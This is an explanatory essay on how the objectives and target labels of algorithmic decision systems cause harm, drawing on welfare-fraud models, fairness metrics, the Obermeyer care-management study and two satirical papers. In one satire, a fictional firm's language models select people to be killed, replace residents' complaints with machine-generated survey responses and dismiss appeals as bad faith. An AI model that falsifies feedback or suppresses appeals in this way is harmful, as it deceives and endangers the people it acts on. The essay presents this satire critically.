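# Harmful objectives in algorithmic decision systems: how to audit and redesign them

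## From a goal to a score to a decision

An algorithmic decision system is software that an organisation uses to decide, or help its staff decide, how to treat individual people. Hospitals use such systems to choose patients for extra care, lenders to set interest rates, and welfare offices to choose which claims to check. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, describe how these systems have spread through public services in North America, where homelessness agencies rank clients by predicted vulnerability and schools rank pupils by risk of dropping out. Such agencies rank people because they usually have less to give than people need.

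Most research on these systems concerns their accuracy and whether their mistakes fall equally on different groups. A system can do well on both and still perform a task that nobody should have given it. A system's objective is what it is built to maximise or minimise. An organisation sets objectives at several points between its first policy aim and the decision letter sent to a claimant.

An invented city receives 1,000 benefit claims and has the staff to check 100. Its organisational goal might be, for example, to pay every claimant the right amount. That goal depends on whether each claim is correct, which the city cannot see on the claim form. This unobserved thing is called the construct. The city instead picks a recorded quantity for a model to predict, such as whether a past check ended in a demand for repayment. This quantity is the target variable, or label. The features are the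 facts about each claim that the model may use, here household size, income and months on benefit.

Engineers then fit the model to past claims by minimising a training loss, a formula that attaches a penalty to each wrong prediction. Under the common logistic loss, if the model gave probability p to an overpayment that did occur, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. The fitted model gives every new claim a score, here a number between 0 and 1. Before the city can act on the scores, it must set a threshold above which it checks a claim. If it has staff for 100 checks, it can sort the claims and check the 100 with the highest scores. The check is the action, and the consequence is its effect on the claimant, which may be nothing, a delayed payment, a home visit or a debt.

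Amsterdam built a system of this kind, and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained its code and documents. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated. Its model used 15 features to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label taken from past investigations. Every application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Flagged applications were not automatically rejected.

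### Three senses of "objective"

The word "objective" can refer to the training loss, the goal of the decision rule (what the city wants from its 100 checks) or the goal of the organisation. These often differ. Suppose one claim has an 80% chance of a €200 overpayment and another has a 30% chance of a €5,000 overpayment. A model trained to predict whether an overpayment occurred ranks the €200 claim first, but a decision rule meant to recover money would rank the €5,000 claim first because its expected yield is €1,500, compared with €160.

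To close such gaps, it can be better to train a model without the organisation's error weights and apply them afterwards. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the diagnosis of pneumonia from chest X-rays, treating a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A model trained without those weights, with its predictions adjusted afterwards, did better in every run than one trained with them, even when errors were weighted 99 to 1 in the evaluation. Weighting the training loss pushes scores up. For a patient whose true probability of pneumonia is q, the best prediction under the weighted loss is 99q / (99q + 1 − q). A 10% chance becomes 0.92 and a 50% chance becomes 0.99, so distinguishing the two patients barely reduces the loss. Training without the weights also did better on a standard image-classification benchmark, though two applications are not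 enough to establish a general rule.

The gap between an organisation's goal and the label can be easy to see. France's family benefits offices, the CAF, pay 13.8 million households a month and use a model to help choose whom to check. According to CAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the offices aim to pay the right amount at the right time. The model has a narrower target, which is an overpayment of at least €600 running for at least six months. Underpayments do not count, although a quarter of the money corrected by checks is owed to claimants. The agency argues that overpayments predominate and last longer, with 60% still uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. That is a fair reason to prioritise overpayments, but the label still groups a household that has been underpaid for two years with households that have been paid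 correctly.

### Three kinds of automation

Some systems do not learn from data. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three kinds of automation, and the objective is in a different place in each.

An organisation can translate written rules into code. For example, the city might check every claim whose declared income is lower than the employer's figure. This approach has no training objective, only the policy and the programmers' interpretation of it. Most automation in welfare offices works this way. Of the 31.5 million checks that CAF made in 2024, 92% were automatic corrections based on data from other agencies. The danger is that such systems apply rules too rigidly. The chapter describes an American system for allocating home care in which an assessor recorded no foot problems for one person because that person was an amputee.

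A model can instead imitate past human judgements, as Amsterdam's did. It is trained to agree with caseworkers regardless of what they based their judgements on, so it also learns their mistakes. Decisions may become more consistent, but the training includes no check on whether the caseworkers had good reasons.

The remaining kind predicts an outcome and bases decisions on the prediction. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) named this predictive optimisation in *Against Predictive Optimization* and limited the term to predictions of future events in a person's life. The textbook chapter also includes predictions of existing properties that the organisation has yet to discover, so its definition covers the French model. The model's designers fitted the current version, in use since January 2026, to 12,000 files that CAF had chosen at random and checked. In 2024, the previous version prompted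 under 1% of all the agency's checks but 46% of the on-site checks by sworn inspectors.

Predictive systems often also imitate past human decisions. In a separate investigation, Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam had trained a model to predict fraud using only data on people the city had already investigated, and that the "fraud" label covered unintended breaches as well as deliberate ones. The model therefore reflected investigators' past choices about whom to investigate and what to count as fraud.

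### What the label changes

If the label for the 1,000 claims is "was investigated before", the top 100 will resemble the people caseworkers used to pick. Flagging a claimant whom the city checked and cleared counts as a success, while flagging an overpaid claimant whom nobody ever checked counts as an error. This year's checks also become next year's labels, which reinforces the pattern. CAF excludes earlier checks from its features and freezes its model for several years, partly to prevent such feedback loops.

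Using "was overpaid" as the label changes both who is on the list and what being on it means. Overpayment is common: 18% of the randomly chosen French files met the model's definition, and DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), the British welfare ministry's annual estimate, found that 21 in 100 claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, were too high. Overpayment also has more to do with complicated circumstances than with dishonesty. Among French households drawing over €250 a month in the top-up for low-paid workers, 42% were in the target group, compared with 11% of households without the top-up. CAF attributes this to the benefit's requirement for frequent declarations of many kinds of income. Only 7% of the checks prompted by the agency's earlier model ended in a finding of fraud. DWP attributes overpayments worth 2.2% of benefit spending to fraud, 0.6%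 to claimant error and 0.4% to official error, so a city using this label could send an inspector to the home of someone whose claim its own staff had miscalculated.

To predict which claimants made an honest mistake, a model needs records labeled by intent, and somebody has to supply those labels. Under the British definitions, an overpayment can count as fraud on suspicion alone, and as claimant error only where there is neither evidence nor suspicion of intent. A model trained on these records would learn officials' suspicions along with claimants' mistakes. An honest mistake may also warrant a different response from fraud, such as a phone call or a clearer form. In *Bias and Fairness*, Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani advise designers to worry most about wrongly included people when an intervention is punitive, and about wrongly omitted people when it is assistive. If the city offers help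 to the 100 claimants it selects, the people harmed are those who needed help but were not selected.

### Right and wrong flags

Suppose the city chooses "was overpaid", and 200 of the 1,000 claims were overpaid, including 60 of the 100 flagged claims.

| | Overpaid | Paid correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 100 |
| Not flagged | 140 (false negatives) | 760 (true negatives) | 900 |
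| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Checking 100 claims at random would find about 20 overpayments, so the model triples the number found. It also puts 40 people who were not overpaid through a check and misses 140 overpayments.

The system flags 100 of 1,000 claimants, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of correctly paid claimants whom the system flags, which is 40 out of 800, or 5%. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, which is 40 out of 100, or 40%. An honest claimant who wants to know the chance of being checked needs the false positive rate, while an inspector who wants to know how likely a flag is to be wrong needs the false discovery rate.

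These statistics become group fairness measures when an auditor compares them across demographic groups. Suppose 250 of the claimants are single parents, 70 of whom were overpaid, and single parents receive 40 of the 100 flags.

| | Single parents | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 250 | 750 |
| Overpaid | 70 | 130 |
| Flagged | 40 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 16 | 24 |
| Share flagged | 16% | 8% |
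| False positive rate | 16 of 180, or 8.9% | 24 of 620, or 3.9% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 40% |

Flags are equally reliable for single parents and other claimants, yet correctly paid single parents are flagged at more than twice the rate of other correctly paid claimants.

A system is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. If all 100 flagged claims had scored 0.6, the city's model would be calibrated across the two groups at that score, because 24 of the 40 single parents and 36 of the 60 others had been overpaid, which is 60% of each group. Those rates also equal the score itself, a stricter property that a model can lose when it is used on a new population. In Amsterdam, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while Amsterdam's manual process had flagged about 7% of recipients, and Lighthouse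 Reports judged the resulting model poorly calibrated.

The company behind COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, defended the tool by saying its scores were calibrated across groups. *Algorithmic Fairness*, an online chapter, reports that among defendants who scored seven, 60% of White and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. Critics pointed to unequal false positive rates. Long (2020) notes in *Fairness in machine learning* that a system usually cannot achieve both calibration and equal false positive rates.

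Which group Amsterdam's first model treated worse depends on the measure used. In the test data, the model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch applicants, with false positive rates of 44% and 26%. But the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, at 40% compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants.

### Who counts as vulnerable

A wrong flag harms some people more than others. Here, people are vulnerable to a decision system when they depend on its decision, have little power to contest it and suffer most from an error. The same person can be vulnerable to a welfare office's decision but not to a car insurer's, since an overcharged driver can try another company. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that government has a monopoly over many consequential decisions, so a claimant who loses has nobody else to ask.

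The three conditions tend to occur together in welfare. Lighthouse Reports found that small errors in Rotterdam led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and sometimes the end of all support. Inspectors on home visits reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. The checks can do damage even when nothing is wrong. In Amnesty International research quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, a Danish claimant likened the experience to "sitting at the end of the gun". A formal right of appeal may not change much. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which the prospect of an appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions only slightly.

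French law prohibits discrimination based on particular vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation. CAF concedes that its model uses information about people's economic situation and targets poorer households more than richer ones, but argues that this is unavoidable because most of the benefits at risk depend on income. A coalition of organisations is contesting the agency's scoring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The coalition has given the court a 2025 internal study that acknowledged discriminatory effects, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

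### Auditing performance and auditing the objective

Every figure in the two tables compares a flag with a label. Rodolfa and colleagues consider this convenient because an auditor can compute the same measures for a model, a judge or a caseworker without knowing how any of them reached a decision. This kind of examination is a performance audit, which establishes how well and how evenly a system meets its existing goal.

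Suppose the city compares two models. One predicts "was overpaid" and has the 40% false discovery rate calculated above. The other predicts "was investigated before", and 85 of its 100 flags match that label, so its false discovery rate is 15%. The second model scores much better, but when city staff check its 100 flagged claims, they find only 25 overpayments, barely more than a random draw would give. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains that the ideal target is unobservable, and that testing against a single stand-in may approve a model that predicts something impermissible, such as race or gender. When the gap between label and construct differs by group, the result is label choice bias, and equal error rates on the faulty label can hide it.

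An objective audit examines whether the system pursues the right goal. This includes comparing the label with the construct it is meant to measure. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) apply the social science concept of validity to this comparison, asking whether the predictive task is legitimate as well as whether the model does it well. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) extend ethical scrutiny to how designers formulate the problem.

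The rest of the audit concerns the goal itself. If the city wants to pay everyone correctly, "was overpaid" is a poor label because it omits everyone who received too little, and a better label would help. If the city only wants to spend less, the same label suits that goal well. The objection is then to the city's policy, and changing the data would not answer it.

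## Why a fair and transparent system can still be wrong

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) takes this problem to its extreme. It imagines a firm that uses an algorithm to pick out isolated elderly people and grinds them into a nutritious slurry, as a solution to food shortages and an ageing population. The title echoes Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729), a satire that recommended Irish infants as food for the rich. Researchers in human-computer interaction occasionally use satire as a method, and this one takes the form of an ordinary research paper in which the firm, the algorithm and all the data are invented.

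In the story, researchers improve the algorithm by the standards of the fairness, accountability and transparency framework.

### An invented audit

The researchers first test the system for fairness by running 900 images through it and comparing how often it selects people of different races and genders. It selects 44.6% of white cisgender men (men who identify with the sex recorded at their birth) but only 1.1% of white non-binary people. A group fairness audit would count this as a serious disparity. To reduce it, the researchers add 3,000 people to the data, a common remedy in machine learning. Every group's selection rate is then between 41.2% and 56.9%.

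The system reaches this rough parity by selecting far more people, although lowering every group's rate to zero would have produced perfect parity. The rate for white cisgender men is still 44.6%, so the group with the original grievance gains nothing. The plain average across the groups rises from about 9% to about 50%. If all the groups were the same size, the firm would now kill about 500 people in every 1,000 instead of 90. A parity measure doesn't reflect this increase because it only compares the groups' rates with one another, so it gives the same result whether every group's rate is 1% or 50%.

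For accountability, each selected person gets ten seconds to object. There is also a 30-day appeal, but it is of little use to anyone the firm has already turned into food. After also making the system more transparent, the researchers declare it more ethical than before.

### The argument and its premises

The satire's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An audit for fairness, accountability and transparency covers only how an organisation carries out its purpose.
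2. A system can therefore pass every check in the audit, whatever its purpose.
3. The mulching system passes every check and is plainly wrong.
4. So passing the checks does not make a system acceptable.

One possible counterexample is enough to show that a fair and transparent system can still be wrong, so the invented data do not weaken the argument. But they provide no evidence about how many real systems have the same fault.

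The claim that audits cover only implementation is accurate for statistical measures but too strong for the framework as a whole. For the mulching firm, a false positive is a sociable pensioner whom the system mistook for a lonely one. An auditor could equalise such errors across groups without asking why lonely pensioners should die. But *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, a set of guidelines from the research community that the satire addresses, recommends that developers write a social impact statement and reassess it at the design stage, before launch and after launch. A team that considers social impact at the design stage can still abandon the project. The guidelines also recommend publishing the statement at launch, and an honest one from the mulching firm would alert the public to its plans.

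The argument against the mulching system does not depend on its ten-second appeal, which is a parody that no competent auditor would approve. The firm could give each selected person a lawyer, a year to prepare and an independent judge, and it would still be killing lonely people if the judge decided only whether each person was as isolated as the firm's rules required. An appeal could prevent this only if the judge had the power to strike down the rule, and the judge would then be reviewing the objective.

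*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) describes a system that could meet common fairness standards and arguably still be wrong. American courts use risk assessment tools to help judges decide which defendants to jail before trial. Green considers a tool that never makes a mistake and so avoids the conflict between calibration and equal error rates at the center of the COMPAS dispute. It would still send a larger share of Black defendants to jail because, Green argues, past and present discrimination has created conditions that put Black Americans at higher risk of committing crimes. Jail before trial takes away defendants' freedom, makes a conviction more likely and reduces their later employment. The tool's perfect record would also make it seem legitimate to jail people for crimes they have not yet committed.

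Many people would reply that a court may hold a defendant who is certain to commit a violent crime if released. Anyone who agrees will not see Green's tool as a counterexample. The mulching system avoids this dispute because nobody defends its purpose, but it is much less like the systems governments use.

### Three objections

Fairness researchers can object that they never claimed these checks were enough. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* separates the relative treatment of groups from legitimacy, which is whether it is fair to deploy a system at all. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that legitimacy must come first because it determines whether a system should have power over people, while fairness concerns how it should use that power. On this view, discussing fairness before legitimacy tacitly endorses the decision-maker's power. The paper adds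 that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without drawing on the political philosophy that explains it.

The objection is right about these researchers, but institutions often act as though the checks were enough. Green observes that debates over using algorithms in pretrial decisions and child welfare depend on evaluations of fairness, and that regulations for government algorithms often call for tests of bias. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Narayanan argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. He is criticizing his own field, since he co-wrote the textbook that separates legitimacy from group treatment.

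A different objection is that real objectives are rarely so evil. Philosophers have had a similar argument about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. The utilitarian R. M. Hare complained that critics relied on "fantastic cases" to make utilitarians look like monsters. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that ordinary moral intuitions may be unreliable in strange cases, but Hare does not show that they are mistaken in these ones. Chang adds that less unusual cases have the same structure, such as a law that discriminates by race to satisfy racist preferences.

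A system can have a respectable stated goal and a harmful objective in practice. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations come to abandon algorithms, describes one in Chile, where the social development ministry gave children risk scores in order to strengthen child protection. An independent audit found that the system relied on variables associated with poverty rather than safety, which led to excessive intervention in poor neighbourhoods. The audit had examined the system's objective, but the ministry rejected the results, and the auditors had no power to change that objective.

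In cases like Chile's, the goal is partly good, so whether the system is acceptable depends on how much harm it does and what the alternatives are. This supports the further objection that audits reduce harm when the goal is acceptable. If the invented city is right to check benefit claims, flagging fewer than the current 8.9% of correctly paid single parents would spare some families an investigation. The satire's conclusion is compatible with this, since an audit can be worth doing even if it isn't sufficient.

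The hardest case is an organisation that will pursue a bad goal whatever auditors do. An auditor might reason that correcting the worst errors will at least mean fewer victims. *A Mulching Proposal* raises the problem of complicity here and invokes Vichy France, the wartime regime that collaborated with Nazi Germany. The researchers in the paper's story know what the firm does, and their work helps it kill more people and improves its reputation. The charge of complicity is much weaker against an auditor who reduces the number of people harmed, or who publishes findings that the organisation wanted to hide. It is strongest when the organisation needs an auditor's approval to continue.

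### Reforms that entrench a system

An auditor who reduces harm today may still help a bad system last longer. Keyes, Hutson and Durbin make this point by quoting *Data Science as Political Action* (2018), an essay by Green that borrows the social philosopher André Gorz's distinction between reformist and non-reformist reforms. Reformist reforms aim only at what is rational and practicable within the existing system, while non-reformist reforms start from what people need and aim for changes that would make it possible. Either kind can be a small step. Equalising the mulching rates is reformist, whereas requiring the firm to obtain each person's consent would be non-reformist, even if the firm stayed in business.

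Green compares data scientists' preference for reformist reforms to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the step with the largest immediate gain. Such an algorithm stops when no single step brings an improvement, even if a better solution exists elsewhere.

The essay's main example is bail. American courts often require defendants to pay for their release before trial, so those who cannot pay stay in jail. Some reformers wanted to replace cash bail with risk assessments, while others wanted to end both cash bail and pretrial detention. Green cites surveys to show that the second change was politically possible. In New York State, 71% of voters supported ending pretrial jail for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. Nationally, 46% supported ending cash bail and 24% opposed it. Green argues that risk assessments made the second change harder by legitimising detention and letting officials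 take credit for reform while blocking anything more substantial. Green adds in a later version that the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long championed the tools, declared in February 2020 that they could "no longer be a part of our solution".

The Institute's reversal is good evidence that the tools disappointed their supporters, but weaker evidence that they prevented something better, because nobody knows what the courts would have done without them. It also shows that supporters of a reformist step can later withdraw their support. Refusing to improve a bad system has drawbacks too, since Green accepts that an accurate tool could help low-risk Black defendants whom judges might otherwise stereotype as dangerous. It is easier to defend Green's more modest recommendation that designers compare an algorithm with other possible reforms, and not only with the status quo. For the mulching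 firm, those alternatives include shutting the system down.

### Matching a community's values

Seven years after the first satire, Keyes and Hutson published a sequel with new co-authors. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) applies the same argument to pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values when people's values differ. It describes a fictional company, ValueMulch, that uses large language models to choose victims according to each community's values, and the results are again invented.

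ValueMulch's model receives a description of a community, a list of its members and a number, T. It returns exactly T people to be mulched. Customers can choose a set of values, such as "Dignity-First" or "Productivity-Optimized" mulching. These values influence who is selected, but not how many. The company admits that a community opposed to mulching might produce "anti-mulching outcomes", which it never wants.

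The definition of a good result has also changed since 2019. The 2019 audit compared groups with one another, whereas ValueMulch compares each group's selection rate with the rate its community prefers. If a community wanted to mulch 30% of its immigrants and the model selected 31%, the error would be one percentage point. ValueMulch's data cover 32 communities, and in the three for which it gives detailed results, the largest error is four points. Under this measure, a system that singles out women is correct if the community wants that result, while the 2019 audit would at least have detected the disparity because it compared selection rates by gender.

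ValueMulch keeps dissent out of its results. It discards survey complaints as outliers and replaces them with machine-generated responses. Selected people again have ten seconds to appeal, and the software classes many appeals as bad-faith attempts to avoid mulching. One satisfied resident remarks, "At least we get a say in how the AI decides to kill". The company treats this as support for pluralistic AI, although residents could choose only between two mulching systems. The paper calls this a forced choice, one that takes for granted that society must use AI and ignores the alternatives.

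In a note outside the fiction, Hong and colleagues say they do not consider all alignment practices evil. They argue that treating the design of values as a technical problem may not be enough if it enables systems to do harm.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, part of the research they satirise, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) describe three ways a model can be pluralistic. It can present the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give answers in the same proportions as a chosen population. Sorensen and colleagues already allow for safety restrictions and suggest excluding some perspectives, such as hate speech. They also warn that a model matching a population will repeat harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

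A developer who followed this advice could rule out mulching only through the restrictions. Sorensen and colleagues define "reasonable" so that an answer can count if large parts of the population agree with it, which means a popular form of cruelty would qualify without a separate restriction.

### People outside the count

Even if a system matches a community's preferences perfectly, acting on them may not be justified. Chang discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a minority disagreeable. Suppose that removing the minority would benefit each member of the majority by g and harm each member of the minority by L. Total welfare rises if the ratio of majority to minority is greater than L/g. A large enough majority therefore always makes removal increase total welfare, even if its members' hatred is not unusually intense.

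A different way of combining preferences can protect the minority. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for combining the utilities of a "jury", the people whose views count:

w = ((1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is the utility of person i, n is the number of people and α sets how heavily the formula penalises inequality. The result is the ordinary average when α = 0. The expression is undefined at α = 1, so the geometric mean replaces it. As α grows, the result approaches the utility of the worst-off person.

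In a hypothetical community of 100 people, each person has a utility of 5. A proposed policy would raise utility to 6 for 95 of them and lower it to 1 for the other five.

| Rule | Before the policy | After, counting all 100 | After, counting only the 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 5 | 5.75 | 6 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 5 | 5.49 | 6 |
| Harmonic mean (α = 2) | 5 | 4.80 | 6 |
| Worst-off person (α → ∞) | 5 | 1 | 6 |

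When all 100 people count, the policy passes under the average and the geometric mean but fails under the harmonic mean and the worst-off rule. If the community leaves the five victims off the jury, the policy passes under every rule. However strongly a formula penalises inequality, it cannot protect someone whose utility it does not include. The people left out might be foreigners, children or anyone who did not answer the survey. Sorensen and colleagues list the choice of whom to represent as a question for further research.

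Adding the victims to the jury is only a partial remedy, because the majority's wishes about them still count. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences about what other people should have. Robert Goodin proposed "input filters" that would exclude certain preferences from the calculation. A filter on external preferences would exclude the majority's wish to be rid of a group it despised, but not its wish for food, which the slurry would provide. Ruling out mulching therefore requires a limit on what people may do to others, however much they would gain.

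Such a limit could come from negotiation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as information about what people care about, not as the thing to maximise. It proposes that AI systems follow norms negotiated by everyone with a stake in them, and that an assistant serving one person should avoid harming others. For judgements about harm, it suggests consulting the people most directly affected, who also tend to know most about the effects. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that people with bad values could negotiate bad norms. They would instead require AI systems to be competent within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Those limits alone would not rule out an openly run mulching programme in a country that had legalised it. Kazeev and Phan keep separate safety limits for requests that are lawful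 but harmful, and those would have to protect the victims.

The argument against matching preferences applies when one group's preferences determine what happens to another. A model that adopts a community's dialect or a user's taste in prose affects only the people whose preferences it matches. But suppose the invented city surveyed its residents about which benefit claimants to investigate, then trained a model to match their answers. Close agreement would show that the model had learned what the residents wanted, but not that the selected claimants had been overpaid or that the city was justified in sending an inspector to their homes.

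## Predicting a proxy instead of the thing that matters

Social scientists would say that a model trained on residents' opinions lacks construct validity as a measure of overpayment. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe depression or intelligence directly.

Construct validity includes discriminant validity, which a depression questionnaire lacks if it mainly detects anxiety. The two conditions often occur together but may need different treatment. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* turns this idea into a statistical test. Developers name an outcome that the model should not be predicting, such as race, and compare the model's average loss on that outcome with its average loss on each acceptable label. The model passes if its loss on the forbidden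 outcome is clearly larger. In a trial on university admissions, a model passed for gender but not for race. A model that does not pass may still be valid, because the test is designed to avoid false passes.

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, explain why ordinary accuracy tests cannot establish construct validity. Testing a model on new data checks how well it predicts the label, not whether the label is a good stand-in for the construct it is meant to measure. Developers often choose a stand-in without realizing it. A hospital that trains a model with medical spending as the label, for example, has assumed that spending is a good measure of need.

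### Calibrated for cost, biased for need

Let H be a patient's true health need, C the cost of their care and R their score, and let A and B be two groups of patients. The score is unbiased with respect to need when

E[H | R, A] = E[H | R, B]

Here E[H | R, A] is the average need of group A patients with score R. The equation defines calibration across groups for need: patients with the same score must be equally sick on average, whichever group they belong to. A developer who trained the model on cost can easily check the same property for cost, E[C | R, A] = E[C | R, B].

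A score can satisfy the cost equation without satisfying the need equation. Suppose each unit of need generates *a* dollars of spending in group A and *b* dollars in group B. If the score is calibrated for cost, patients with a given score have the same average cost, *c*, in both groups. Their average need is then *c*/*a* in group A and *c*/*b* in group B, which are equal only if *a* = *b*. If group B has poorer access to care, *b* is smaller than *a*, so its members are sicker on average than group A members with the same score.

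For example, two patients each have four chronic illnesses. One can see a doctor easily and generates $8,000 a year in costs. The other lives far from a clinic, cannot take time off work and generates $6,000. A hospital uses a model to predict each patient's annual costs and offers extra care to those predicted to cost more than $7,000. Even if the model predicts both costs perfectly, the hospital accepts the first patient and turns away the second. At $1,500 per illness, the second patient would need a fifth illness to qualify.

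More data and better engineering would not help the second patient, because the predictions are already perfect. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment of this kind, the Oracle Test, to identify the concerns that would remain if a model predicted its label without error. Here the remaining concern is label choice bias, because the gap between cost and need is larger for the group with poorer access.

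### The care management study

The best-known evidence of label choice bias comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The paper studied software that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified the software as Optum's Impact Pro. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

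Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but here a large academic hospital provided the software's inputs, scores and training label, along with records of what later happened to the patients. The main sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. Each year the software used the previous year's insurance claims to score every patient. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The software did not use race as an input. Its training label was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year.

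At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also indicated that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a long-term measure of blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate from earlier research that such a difference in blood pressure implies 7.6% higher mortality, and such a difference in HbA1c implies 30% higher mortality.

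The software was nevertheless well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The disparity in health arose because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was still $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The paper suggests possible causes of the lower spending, including transport, work commitments, discrimination and distrust of doctors, but doesn't measure how much each contributed.

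Black patients in the sample were sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2, so comparing selection rates alone would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, which an auditor might have taken as evidence that the software favoured them.

### Changing only the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way but on different labels. They trained on two thirds of the data and tested on the rest. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

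| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues say that all the models performed reasonably well on every outcome. Even so, the patients chosen by the chronic conditions model accounted for about a quarter less spending and about 40% more illness than those chosen by the cost model. Switching from cost to chronic conditions would therefore help a hospital find its sickest patients but make it harder for an insurer to find its most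 expensive ones. The experiment cannot establish which goal is right, or whether the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared the same three label types using a different metric, based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the metric differed significantly between Black and White patients under both cost labels but not under the chronic conditions label. Among lower-risk patients, differences remained under all three.

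The most widely quoted figure from the 2019 study comes from a separate simulation that did not involve a new label. Starting from the original scores, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's race and actual number of chronic conditions, but a hospital choosing patients for the coming year would not yet know that number. The 46.5% therefore measures how large the disparity was, and no model in the study achieved it.

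Later authors sometimes confuse the two results. *The PALLI-AI Framework* (Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz, 2026), a checklist for AI in palliative care, says that correcting the target caused the increase to 46.5%. The label experiment showed a smaller increase, in which predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group.

### How much doctors corrected

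Optum called the study's conclusion "misleading", according to a 2019 news report in the AI Incident Database. The company said its cost model was only one of many elements used to choose patients, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise.

The study had already examined what happened after doctors saw the scores. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the health system had enrolled the same number of patients at random from each band of scores, 18.3% would have been Black, and chance could easily explain the difference. If it had taken the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from each band, the share would have been 26.9%, so doctors could have corrected much more of the bias without departing from the scores.

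Enrolment also depended on administrative rules and other factors that the researchers could not observe, so these figures do not measure doctors' judgement alone. They still give a hospital little reason to rely on doctors to correct for a bad label. The system also prompted doctors only about patients above the 55th percentile, so doctors might never notice a sick patient with a low score.

### Replications and repairs

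Optum repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

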